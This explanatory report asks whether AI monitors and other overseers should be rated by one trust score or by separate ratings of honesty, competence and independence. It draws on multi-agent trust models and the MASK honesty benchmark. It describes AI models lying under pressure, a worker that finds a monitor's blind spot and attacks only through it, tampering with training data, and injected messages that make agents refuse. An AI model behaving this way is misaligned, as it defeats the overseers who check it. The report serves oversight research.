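# Should AI overseers be trusted along several dimensions or by one score?

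## What is an oversight chain, and what does it mean to trust a link in it?

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. AI companies increasingly give part of this work to other AI models, which people and outside organisations then check. This creates an oversight chain, a series of overseers running from an AI worker up to people, in which each checks the work or verdicts of the one below. An overseer is any person, model or organisation whose verdict on an AI system's behaviour others rely on.

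Two roles for AI overseers come up often in the research. A judge grades outputs or decides which answer is right, often to supply a training signal, the feedback from which a model learns. A monitor watches the actions of an AI agent in use and flags bad ones. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. One model could do both jobs, but the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers may want to avoid training on a monitor's verdicts. The model in training could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

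People at the top of a chain see little of what happens at the bottom, so they have to decide how much to rely on each link in between. They can record that decision as one number per overseer, or as separate ratings of its honesty, its competence on different kinds of tasks, and its independence.

### Why AI models now do some of the checking

Part of the reason is volume. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, says that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies and, where progress was easy to verify, completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Reading every step of such a project would use up much of the time saved. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that review quality can drop when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that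 agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with their own subagents, which makes it hard for a person to follow them in real time and override them.

The other part is difficulty. Shah and colleagues point out that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability between system and overseer widens. They see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI systems at human level, so they treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for. They plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems rather than rely on people alone. The same worry motivates research on weak-to-strong supervision, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, and on debate, where a judge hears models argue against each other.

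AI judges can also notice things that people miss. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes reasoning models that read real conversations and pick up subtle signs in users' reactions that a model had failed them. Some of those users had not realised anything was wrong.

AI overseers still make mistakes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but concedes that this method, like every other known one, misses some misbehaviour. A method that works now may also stop working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, found that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models that reason in readable text. It counted more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.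 Any rating of an overseer, whether one score or several, will therefore need updating.

### A chain with four links

A simple chain has a worker model, an AI monitor, a human reviewer and an outside evaluator. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the first three links work inside AI companies. The worker carries out a task and leaves a transcript of its actions. The monitor, a separate model, reads transcripts and passes the suspicious ones to human reviewers, who judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. This monitoring is called "offline" because it happens after the worker has acted.

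Some monitors can step in sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor follows the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at the record and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

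An outside evaluator works from what the company shows it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they monitored AI use in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts could be shared more widely, and METR then published one report on all four. An evaluator can also examine a company's tests instead of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

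At each step up the chain, less information gets through. A human reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts cannot correct the monitor's misses. GovAI found that the published figures make this loss hard to measure. Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts that staff build to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a person. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, but GovAI argues that outsiders learn little from this if the employees catch only obvious cases.

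*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of an oversight chain in a hospital. A radiologist spots a wrong output from a diagnostic system, overrides it and reports the pattern. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns as they emerge and weighs their effect on patients. A governance committee can restrict the system to certain patient groups. Reading a scan and reading a trend across thousands of scans are different skills, and someone good at the first may have no practice in the second.

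### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. In an oversight chain, trust is a belief held by whoever relies on a link, such as a human reviewer's belief that the monitor will flag an attack. The monitor is trustworthy if it would in fact flag the attack. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes that trust and trustworthiness do not always match, since people trust systems that do not deserve it and fail to trust sound systems whose behaviour they cannot inspect.

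A reviewer who opens fifty flagged transcripts and finds real trouble in all fifty has good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms, but no evidence about what it missed. The reviewer could therefore trust the monitor more than they should. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sample unflagged cases to estimate misses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes testing human overseers in a similar way, by slipping known-bad outputs into the stream of requests they are asked to approve and counting how many they catch.

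Others also need to trust an overseer less if it passes up its evidence along with its verdict, because they can check some of its reasoning. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more generally that the AI risk field cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement.

Philosophers also disagree about how much a single act of trust covers. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) reports that many of them analyse trust as a relation between three things: the person who trusts, the one they trust, and the action they expect. On that account, "I trust this monitor" is incomplete until the speaker says what they trust it to do. D'Cruz (2020), in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, discusses the formula "X trusts Y in domain of interaction D" and asks whether distrust has the same structure. It may not, because distrust may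 spread from one domain to several, or to all of them. A reviewer who learns that a monitor deliberately misreported one transcript would find it hard to doubt only its reports on similar transcripts.

### One score or a profile

A scalar trust score is one number meant to say how far an overseer can be relied on for everything. A trust profile is a set of separate ratings of one overseer, one for each dimension. (*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the similar phrase "trustworthiness profile" for something else, the set of commitments that an AI system ought to fulfil. A trust profile records how an overseer actually does.)

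An overseer is honest if it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If a monitor calls a transcript clean when it contains an attack, the reviewer cannot tell from the verdict whether the monitor honestly missed the attack or recognised it and lied. The word "believes" has to be read loosely for models. Shah and colleagues, who worry about systems that give convincing answers they know to be wrong, say they use a very expansive notion of knowledge, which includes even an "instinctive" bias learned in training.

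Competence by domain is how often an overseer's beliefs are right on a given kind of task. A monitor might recognise stolen passwords nearly every time but be poor at recognising a rigged experiment.

Independence has two senses, and a rating that combines them will mislead. One is statistical independence, which means that the overseer doesn't share the errors of the system it oversees. If the worker and the monitor are copies of one model, both may well accept the same false claim, and then nobody flags it. Shah and colleagues mean this kind of independence when they advise companies to separate the people who attack a set of safeguards from the people who built it, so that the two groups share fewer blind spots.

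An overseer has independence of interest when it has no stake in the verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists this separately from expertise. It says an evaluator should know how to assess frontier models, and should also not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Money is the most obvious stake, but there are others. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that METR also needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested.

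An overseer can have either kind of independence without the other. A nonprofit with no stake in the outcome may still repeat the mistakes of the company's own monitor if its staff rely on the same AI model. An employee who owns shares in the company but uses a different method could find what the monitor missed, but would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Independence of interest can also change from one job to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later under different terms, which let Anthropic redact non-public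 information and let METR disclose that it had done so. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single independence rating for METR would hide the difference between the two arrangements.

### Two monitors with the same score

A single score can hide which kinds of attack a monitor misses. In an invented example, a company tests two monitors on 1,000 synthetic attacks, all of which should be flagged. In 100 of the attacks, the worker tampers with training data. The other 900 are of various other kinds. Monitor A catches 90% of every kind. Monitor B catches every attack except the 100 that involve tampering, so it also scores 90%.

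| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering attacks caught (of 100) | 90 | 0 |
| Other attacks caught (of 900) | 810 | 900 |
| All attacks caught (of 1,000) | 900 | 900 |
| Scalar trust score | 90% | 90% |

If a worker tampers with training data three times, Monitor B is certain to miss all three. If Monitor A's misses are independent, its chance of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Monitor B's score also holds only for the mix of attacks in the test. If tampering rises from a tenth of attacks to half, Monitor A still catches 90%, but Monitor B catches only 50%. A worker that had found Monitor B's blind spot could attack only by tampering, and Monitor B would catch none of it.

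How much this matters depends on how much harm each kind of miss does. Suppose a missed ordinary attack does 1 unit of harm and a missed case of tampering does 10. Monitor A's misses then do 90 + (10 × 10) = 190 units of harm, and Monitor B's do 100 × 10 = 1,000. But if a missed case of tampering does only a tenth of a unit, Monitor A's misses do 91 units and Monitor B's do 10, so Monitor B is much better despite its blind spot. Equal scores mean equal expected harm only if every miss does the same harm and the mix of attacks doesn't change.

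Knowing the profile can even make Monitor B the better choice where tampering would do serious harm. The company could send every transcript in which an agent edits training data to a human reviewer. If that reviewer makes no mistakes, Monitor B and the reviewer together catch all 1,000 attacks, while Monitor A with the same reviewer still misses 90. The reviewer will also have to spend time checking harmless edits to training data.

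The company has to find the blind spot first. If its test had contained no tampering, Monitor B would have scored 100% and beaten Monitor A. To prevent this, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires audits to include the kinds of cases in which people expect the monitor to fail. OpenAI replayed past incidents to test its new monitoring for long-running models. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more than before, and also reported the severity of the misses, all of which it judged to be minor.

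### The disagreement

Supporters of a profile consider the two monitors typical. They think averaging everything into a single score hides what a careful user needs to know, such as where an overseer fails, whether it would report what it found, and whether its mistakes overlap with those of the system below it.

Supporters of a single score point out that ratings feed into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a company installs a monitor or a reviewer opens a transcript. However many ratings there are, somebody must weigh them against each other to reach one answer. Some tools already output a single number. Shah and colleagues mention classifiers for catching misuse that give a probability of harm, though this rates the case in hand and not the overseer. Separate ratings also require more data. With a hundred test attacks, a measured catch rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage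 points, and measuring ten kinds of attack equally well takes a thousand. With fewer cases, an apparent blind spot may be due to chance. More ratings also leave more room for confusion and let a company quote whichever one flatters its overseer.

Supporters of a profile can reply that each decision needs one answer, but not every decision has to weigh the ratings the same way. A team that guards training data and a team that guards passwords could give the same ratings different weights, while a ready-made score fixes the weights for both. Opponents can reply that the choice of weights makes little difference if good overseers tend to be good at everything. Whether they are, and whether anyone can measure the dimensions separately at a reasonable cost, are questions of fact.

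## How have researchers modelled trust between software agents?

Computer scientists faced the choice between one rating and several in the 1990s, when they began designing software agents that hand tasks to one another. Each agent needed a rule for deciding which others to rely on. Stephen Marsh proposed one of the first such rules in 1994, according to *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025).

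Marsh represented trust as a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to, but not including, +1 (blind trust). He excluded +1 because he thought that trust involves weighing evidence and blind trust does not. An agent x has a general trust in another agent y, written T<sub>x</sub>(y), and a situational trust, T<sub>x</sub>(y, α), which covers only situation α. For example, Marsh said he would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

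Marsh's agents still act on one number, which Griffiths (2005) describes in *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust* as a weighted combination of an agent's general trust and its trust in similar situations. Griffiths objects to the computation this requires, since the agent has to work out which situations are similar and keep a value for each. A more serious problem for overseers is that an agent cannot tell from a low number whether the other agent is unable or unwilling to do the task.

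### Trust as a set of beliefs

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) distinguish inability from unwillingness. They treat trust as a set of beliefs that one agent, x, holds about another agent, y, and a goal. The main beliefs are that y can do the task (competence), that y will do it (disposition), that x needs y's help or at least does better with it (dependence), and that y's work will achieve the goal (fulfilment).

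Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they think people who face the same overall risk may decide differently depending on its source. Somebody might give a nearly impossible task to a partner they trust completely, yet refuse to give an easy one to a partner they doubt. If the risk comes from the surroundings, the person delegating can add safeguards, but if it comes from the partner, they have to work on the partner's skill or motives.

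Even so, Castelfranchi and Falcone combine these beliefs into a single "degree of trust", as they had already done in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems). They multiply x's levels of confidence that y has the opportunity to act, is able to act, and will act. Suppose a human reviewer is sure that two monitors, C and D, see every transcript. The reviewer gives Monitor C a 0.6 chance of recognising an attack and a 0.9 chance of reporting one it recognises. For Monitor D the two figures are reversed, so both products are 0.54. If more training raised each monitor's ability to 0.95, Monitor C's product would rise to 0.855 and Monitor D's only to 0.57. The product is enough for choosing between the monitors today, but the reviewer needs the separate figures to decide which one to train.

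Castelfranchi and Falcone state that multiplying also assumes the beliefs are independent. They add a separate limit on acceptable damage, so that x can refuse to delegate however likely success seems. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues build on their work but argue that reducing trust to a number loses important properties, so they offer a qualitative analysis instead.

A second list of ingredients comes from research on organisations, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 that people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) quote the definitions in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*. Ability is skill within a specific domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than profit, and integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts. Ability is close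 to what an overseer's trust profile would record as competence by domain. Honesty would fall under integrity if the person who trusts counts it among their principles, and benevolence overlaps with independence of interest. Raters may not be able to tell the three apart.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out that ability depends only on the person being judged, while benevolence and integrity also depend on who is judging. An outside evaluator might be benevolent towards the public but not towards the company that hired it, so a single published rating of its benevolence could not serve both. In their main example, a software agent judges a person who is driving a car on its instructions. The agent takes over when it recognises danger. To decide when to do so, it estimates the driver's ability, benevolence and integrity, and combines them into a single score using a weighted sum.

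Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues refuse to take that last step. Their 2025 paper, *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, keeps competence, benevolence and integrity as three separate results:

- An agent is competent for a plan only if its knowledge, skills and resources each reach a threshold on every part of the plan, so strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another.
- It is benevolent enough if the plan would not cost it more of what it values than it is willing to give up.
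- Its integrity is higher the closer the plan comes to satisfying the principles of the agent that delegates.

Leeftink and colleagues think that different tasks call for different emphasis, and that separate results let an agent make limited use of a partner it does not fully trust. They published code for an example scenario, which shows that a program can keep the three separate. They report no measurements, so the paper does not show whether this improves the program's choices.

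### Griffiths's model, step by step

Griffiths did measure the results of using several ratings. His agents sell services to one another, and each agent keeps four values between 0 and 1 for every partner:

- **Success** is the likelihood that the partner will complete the task.
- **Cost** is the likelihood that it will charge no more than expected.
- **Timeliness** is the likelihood that it will finish no later than expected.
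- **Quality** is the likelihood that its results will be as good as expected.

All four trust values start at the same level, which is high for an optimistic agent and low for a pessimistic one. After each task, the agent checks whether the result met its expectation on each dimension. If it did, the value T for that dimension rises by ω × T × (1 − T), and if it did not, T falls by an amount given by the same formula. The weight ω sets how strongly the agent reacts, and it can differ for successes and failures. With ω at 0.5, a value of 0.5 moves to 0.625 after a success or 0.375 after a failure.

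A trust value of 0.9 falls only to 0.855 after a failure, so a partner with a good record loses little for one lapse. That seems fair for a late delivery, but much too forgiving for a monitor that deliberately misreported a transcript. Trust values also drift back towards the starting value when the agent has no new experience of a partner, because the partner may have changed.

Before choosing, the agent sorts each trust value into one of several equal bands. With ten bands, a value of 0.35 goes into band 4. This makes the agent ignore most tiny differences, though not those that straddle a boundary: 0.5 goes into band 5 and 0.50001 into band 6. The agent then calculates a performance value for each partner by raising every factor to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

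PV = f₁^μ₁ × f₂^μ₂ × … × fₙ^μₙ, where the weights μ add up to 1.

The factors include the four trust values and the partner's advertised price and quality. A lower price should count for more, so the agent enters price as the highest price on offer, plus 1, minus the partner's price.

Griffiths works through a choice between two partners, α and β. In the table, an arrow points from the raw figure to the one used in the formula.

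| Factor | Partner α | Partner β | Weight, first task | Weight, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised cost | 8 → 3 | 10 → 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Advertised quality | 9 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Trust: success | 0.93 → 10 | 0.42 → 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Trust: cost | 0.63 → 7 | 0.95 → 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Trust: timeliness | 0.81 → 9 | 0.77 → 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Trust: quality | 0.42 → 5 | 0.71 → 8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

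For the first task, the agent cares slightly more about success than about anything else. Partner α gets 3^0.16 × 9^0.16 × 10^0.2 × 7^0.16 × 9^0.16 × 5^0.16 = 6.741 and partner β gets 5.411, so the agent picks α. For the second task, it cares mostly about cost and quality. Neither partner has changed and the agent has learned nothing new about them, but α now gets 5.965 and β gets 6.116, so it picks β.

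An agent that kept only the average of the four trust values would have rated α at 0.70 and β at 0.71. It would have picked β both times, including for the task where success mattered most, despite β's success value of 0.42. Sorting the averages into ten bands would still have favoured β, because 0.70 falls into band 7 and 0.71 into band 8.

Griffiths tested the model in a simulation of grid computing, in which organisations share computers. Thirty agents each generated 500 tasks to delegate, and he averaged the results over ten runs. He compared his model with using a single general trust value and with choosing by advertised cost, by advertised quality, or at random.

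The single value and the four values tied for the fewest failed tasks once the agents used more than ten bands. Choosing by advertised cost led to 3,902 failures and choosing by advertised quality led to 1,313, both more than choosing at random did. Unreliable agents in the simulation tended to advertise high quality and then perform badly.

With more than about twenty bands, the four values consistently produced results of 30% better quality than the other methods. But with more than 25 bands, Griffiths's model had the highest price per completed task of any method. He argues that the overall cost is typically much lower when it includes failures and poor work, though his graphs show only the price charged. The weights made the most difference when many agents were unreliable.

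For overseers, this experiment suggests that one number can be enough if only task failure matters. Several numbers help when a user also cares about something else, and they help more when the candidates vary widely. The 30% gain may not come entirely from the extra dimensions, because the agents with a single value compared exact values rather than bands. Griffiths reports that these agents typically ended up using just one partner because they treated tiny differences as real.

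### Counting outcomes and rating by aspect

Other researchers kept the single number but recorded how much evidence supported it. The standard example is TRAVOS, which Teacy and colleagues published in 2006. Hu and Rong describe it as a probabilistic model that calculates confidence intervals for a partner's reliability. An agent counts each past interaction as a success or a failure and represents the partner's reliability by a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the expected reliability after s successes and f failures is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

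A partner with 8 successes in 10 tasks has an expected reliability of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A partner with 80 successes in 100 has an expected reliability of 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The estimates are close, but the agent can be much surer of the second. Griffiths's agents only check that they have enough experience of a partner, and he left using confidence in the choice itself to future work.

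A single reliability score is limited because somebody has to decide what counts as a success. If late and wrong results both count as failures, the agent cannot tell a slow partner from a bad one. One remedy is to run a separate copy of the model for each kind of service. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) recommends this because beliefs about trust are specific to the service. But each copy then has less evidence, so its estimate is less certain. With 32 successes in 40 tasks, the standard deviation of the estimated reliability is 0.06. If the 40 tasks are split evenly over four services, with 8 successes in each, it is 0.12 for every service.

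REGRET, a model by Sabater and Sierra from the early 2000s, divides the ratings by aspect instead. A buyer rates a seller separately on price, delivery and quality, then combines the weighted ratings into an overall rating of the seller. Every purchase provides evidence on all three aspects, so rating them separately does not require more purchases. The same is true of Griffiths's four dimensions.

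The complaint that a profile needs more data than a single score is truer of some dimensions than others. Rating a monitor separately on each kind of attack takes more test cases, because each attack is of only one kind. Recording how quickly the monitor responded and how clearly it explained itself takes almost no extra work. Honesty is harder to add, since an ordinary test of competence doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake.

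Rating by aspect has other drawbacks. Agents in REGRET share their impressions, and Griffiths warns that sharing works only if agents agree on what a rating means. Such agreement is harder to reach with several ratings than with one. Marsh himself later complained, in *And so, to Calculations*, that trust models had grown too complex for anyone without a doctorate in mathematics to follow. A human reviewer who cannot follow how a rating was produced will also struggle to notice when it is wrong.

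### Agents built on language models

All of these trust models assume that an agent keeps track of whom it trusts, which language models do not do by default. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that agents built on language models treat every incoming message alike, which lets one compromised agent mislead a whole group. They propose rating each message before it arrives.

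They use six dimensions, which they based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation:

- factual accuracy
- logical consistency
- relevance to the task
- freedom from bias
- clarity
- quality of the writing

To train detectors, they assembled more than 20,000 messages. Some were sound, and each of the others broke exactly one of the six standards.

The detectors use a model's attention weights rather than asking the model for its opinion. These weights are numbers that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes when the model processes the latest one. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message in context and calculates attention in 32 layers, each with 32 parallel units called heads. He and colleagues average each head's attention to the message across the layers, which leaves 32 numbers. Six simple statistical classifiers (logistic regressions) turn these numbers into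 probabilities, one for each kind of violation. The system blocks the message if any probability passes its threshold, so a well-written, relevant and logical message should still fail if it contains a false claim.

The detectors were much better at some dimensions than at others. They caught 99% of irrelevant messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. For factual errors, they caught 91% but wrongly flagged 33%. He and colleagues therefore send doubtful cases to a second model that can search the web. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that factual errors were the one dimension that needed this second check.

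They then attacked groups of agents that were answering questions in physics, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The system caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, and flagged between 7% and 10% of messages when there was no attack. In one attack, an intruder rewrote messages so that the group would refuse to answer. On physics questions, when all agents were connected to each other, this attack succeeded 94.6% of the time without the system and 23.5% with it. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one reading their messages, the system still caught between 78% and 89% of malicious messages.

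These results do not show that six dimensions are better than one. He and colleagues compared their method with a single score, based on how surprising a message is to a language model, which caught between 43% and 65%. But when they asked GPT-4o to rate messages on the same six dimensions, it caught only between 50% and 68%, so most of the improvement seems to come from using attention weights. A fairer test of the dimensions would be to train one classifier on the same 32 numbers to give a single verdict.

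The system also keeps a record of each agent's scores on all six dimensions over time. But He and colleagues used only one number from that record to decide whether to expel an agent, the share of its messages that the system had flagged over the last 20 queries. They removed any agent above 80%. This caught every attacking agent in their tests and removed no innocent ones. The rule suits attackers that misbehave constantly, but an agent that sent one harmful message in five would stay, and only the message filter could block its harmful messages. He and colleagues discuss attackers that behave well at first to build up trust, but did not test any.

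Hu and Rong look at where trust comes from rather than what it is about. They compare six sources of trust that designers have built into the protocols agents use to find, message and pay each other.

| Source | What an agent relies on | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Credentials that the partner or a third party has signed | They can outlast the good behaviour they certify |
| Claim | The partner's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
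| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the partner did | A harmful program can also run exactly as designed |
| Stake | A deposit that the partner loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier partners | Partners can collude, or behave well until the stakes are high |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the partner can do | Tight limits also block useful work |

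Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) relies mainly on claims and constraints. AP2, a payments protocol from Google, PayPal and others, adds signed mandates that show what a user authorised an agent to buy. Ethereum's ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on a blockchain, lets developers choose between client feedback and several ways of checking an agent's work. In one of these checks, other parties stake their own money and rerun the task.

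Hu and Rong conclude that no single source is enough. They propose four tiers that require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. For high-stakes actions, a good reputation can help rank the candidates but never replaces proof. They also want reputations to cover several qualities, such as accuracy and compliance with security rules, and to reset when an agent gets a new underlying model. Their conclusions come from comparing designs, not from an experiment. The advice about new models applies directly to AI monitors, since a company that replaces the model behind its monitor has in effect appointed a new overseer.

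### From choosing partners to choosing overseers

Most of these models help an agent decide whom to work with. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a standard for trust between agents that coordinate, separates this decision from whether to trust an agent's judgement about other agents. An overseer's whole job is to supply such judgements, so the older models apply differently to overseers.

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) models trust as one agent's prediction that another will provide good service, based on the outcomes of earlier dealings. The biggest difference between this setting and AI oversight is the feedback. An agent that pays for a calculation soon finds out if the result is late or missing, but a reviewer may never find out whether a monitor was right to call a transcript clean.

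Suppose a company's monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain attacks. It flags five of the attacks, and a reviewer confirms all five but reads no other transcripts. If the company counts every verdict as a success until somebody finds an error, the formula for the beta distribution gives a reliability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. If the company counts only the five confirmed flags, the formula gives 6/7, or 86%. The monitor caught only half the attacks. Splitting the rating into dimensions would not correct this, because each dimension would still lack evidence about the unflagged transcripts.

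The people or agents who supply ratings may also have the wrong incentives. A customer who rates a seller usually wants good work, but if worker agents could rate the monitors that check them, they might prefer the ones that let the most work through. Deposits also have a problem, because Hu and Rong note that they work only if somebody can reliably establish fault. An overseer could do that when a partner is at fault, but someone else has to find out when the overseer is.

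None of these models accounts for statistical independence between agents' errors either. Marsh's T<sub>x</sub>(y, α) depends on who trusts, whom they trust and in what situation. For an overseer, it would also have to depend on whose work is being checked, because a monitor can share all of one worker's blind spots and none of another's. Independence matters less when choosing a partner, because an agent usually needs only one that does the job well. A company that wants two monitors to back each other up could use Griffiths's formula to pick the two with the highest performance values and end up with two copies of the same model.

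## Are honesty and competence separate, and can raters tell them apart?

Rating honesty and competence separately is worthwhile only if overseers can differ in one without differing equally in the other, and if the people or models rating them can see the difference. If raters gave high marks for everything to any overseer they liked, the separate ratings would repeat one score under several headings.

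### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Early tests of honesty in language models often measured ability as well. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defined honesty as admitting ignorance, not deceiving people, and giving the same answer when a question is reworded. A weak model can fail the last of these without being dishonest.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two. The name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test compares what a model says about the proposition in separate conversations:

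- **Belief.** The researchers ask a neutral question three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, B. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief on the matter.
- **Statement.** The researchers then give the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that already contains the falsehood. What it says about the proposition is its statement, S.

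Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the results. The model lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it was inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4% and a model writes 3% under pressure. If it believes the rate was 3%, it is honest but wrong. If it believes the rate was 11.4%, it is accurate but lying.

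The definition of a lie also requires an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody, rather than testing each response for intent. They checked the automatic grading by hand on 150 examples, and the final labels agreed with the hand check 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

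MASK omits the neutral questions in about a quarter of its examples because the prompt itself supplies the relevant fact. These examples are the closest to a monitor's job, since a monitor is given the transcript. But a monitor can still form a wrong belief if it fails to recognise what the transcript shows.

### Accuracy and honesty in the same models

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

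The honesty score behind the second figure is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model lied. Evasive answers and the lack of a stable belief therefore both raise the score. The table gives results for five of the models, in percentages. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Honest share of clear answers |
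|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.4 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 30.9 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 51 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally accurate, but Gemini lied nearly twice as often. Someone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have missed the difference in honesty.

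The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, has the best honesty score of the five, at 86.9%, mostly because it had no clear belief to contradict. When it did commit itself, it lied about half the time. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 told the truth equally often, and their honesty scores differ only because Llama evaded where DeepSeek lied. That difference still matters in an oversight chain, because a reviewer who gets an evasive verdict at least knows to open the transcript.

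Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. Larger models still scored lower on honesty, but the correlation was weaker. It disappeared when the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote that they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

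Later results weaken even the more cautious claim. The blog post *smarter models lie less* compared scores on the public MASK leaderboard with three tests of ability and found positive correlations with all of them: 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles), 0.47 with LiveBench and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, though the last could be due to chance. The post used newer models and measured ability instead of computation, so both results can be right.

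The size of the correlation matters more than its sign when choosing between one score and several. Even a correlation of 0.52 means that differences in models' ability account for only about 27% of the variation in their honesty scores.

### Results on newer models

The gap between developers has stayed wide. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. The way a model is run can matter too. With the same training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first. More reasoning did not help OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored between 47% and 50% at all three of its reasoning settings.

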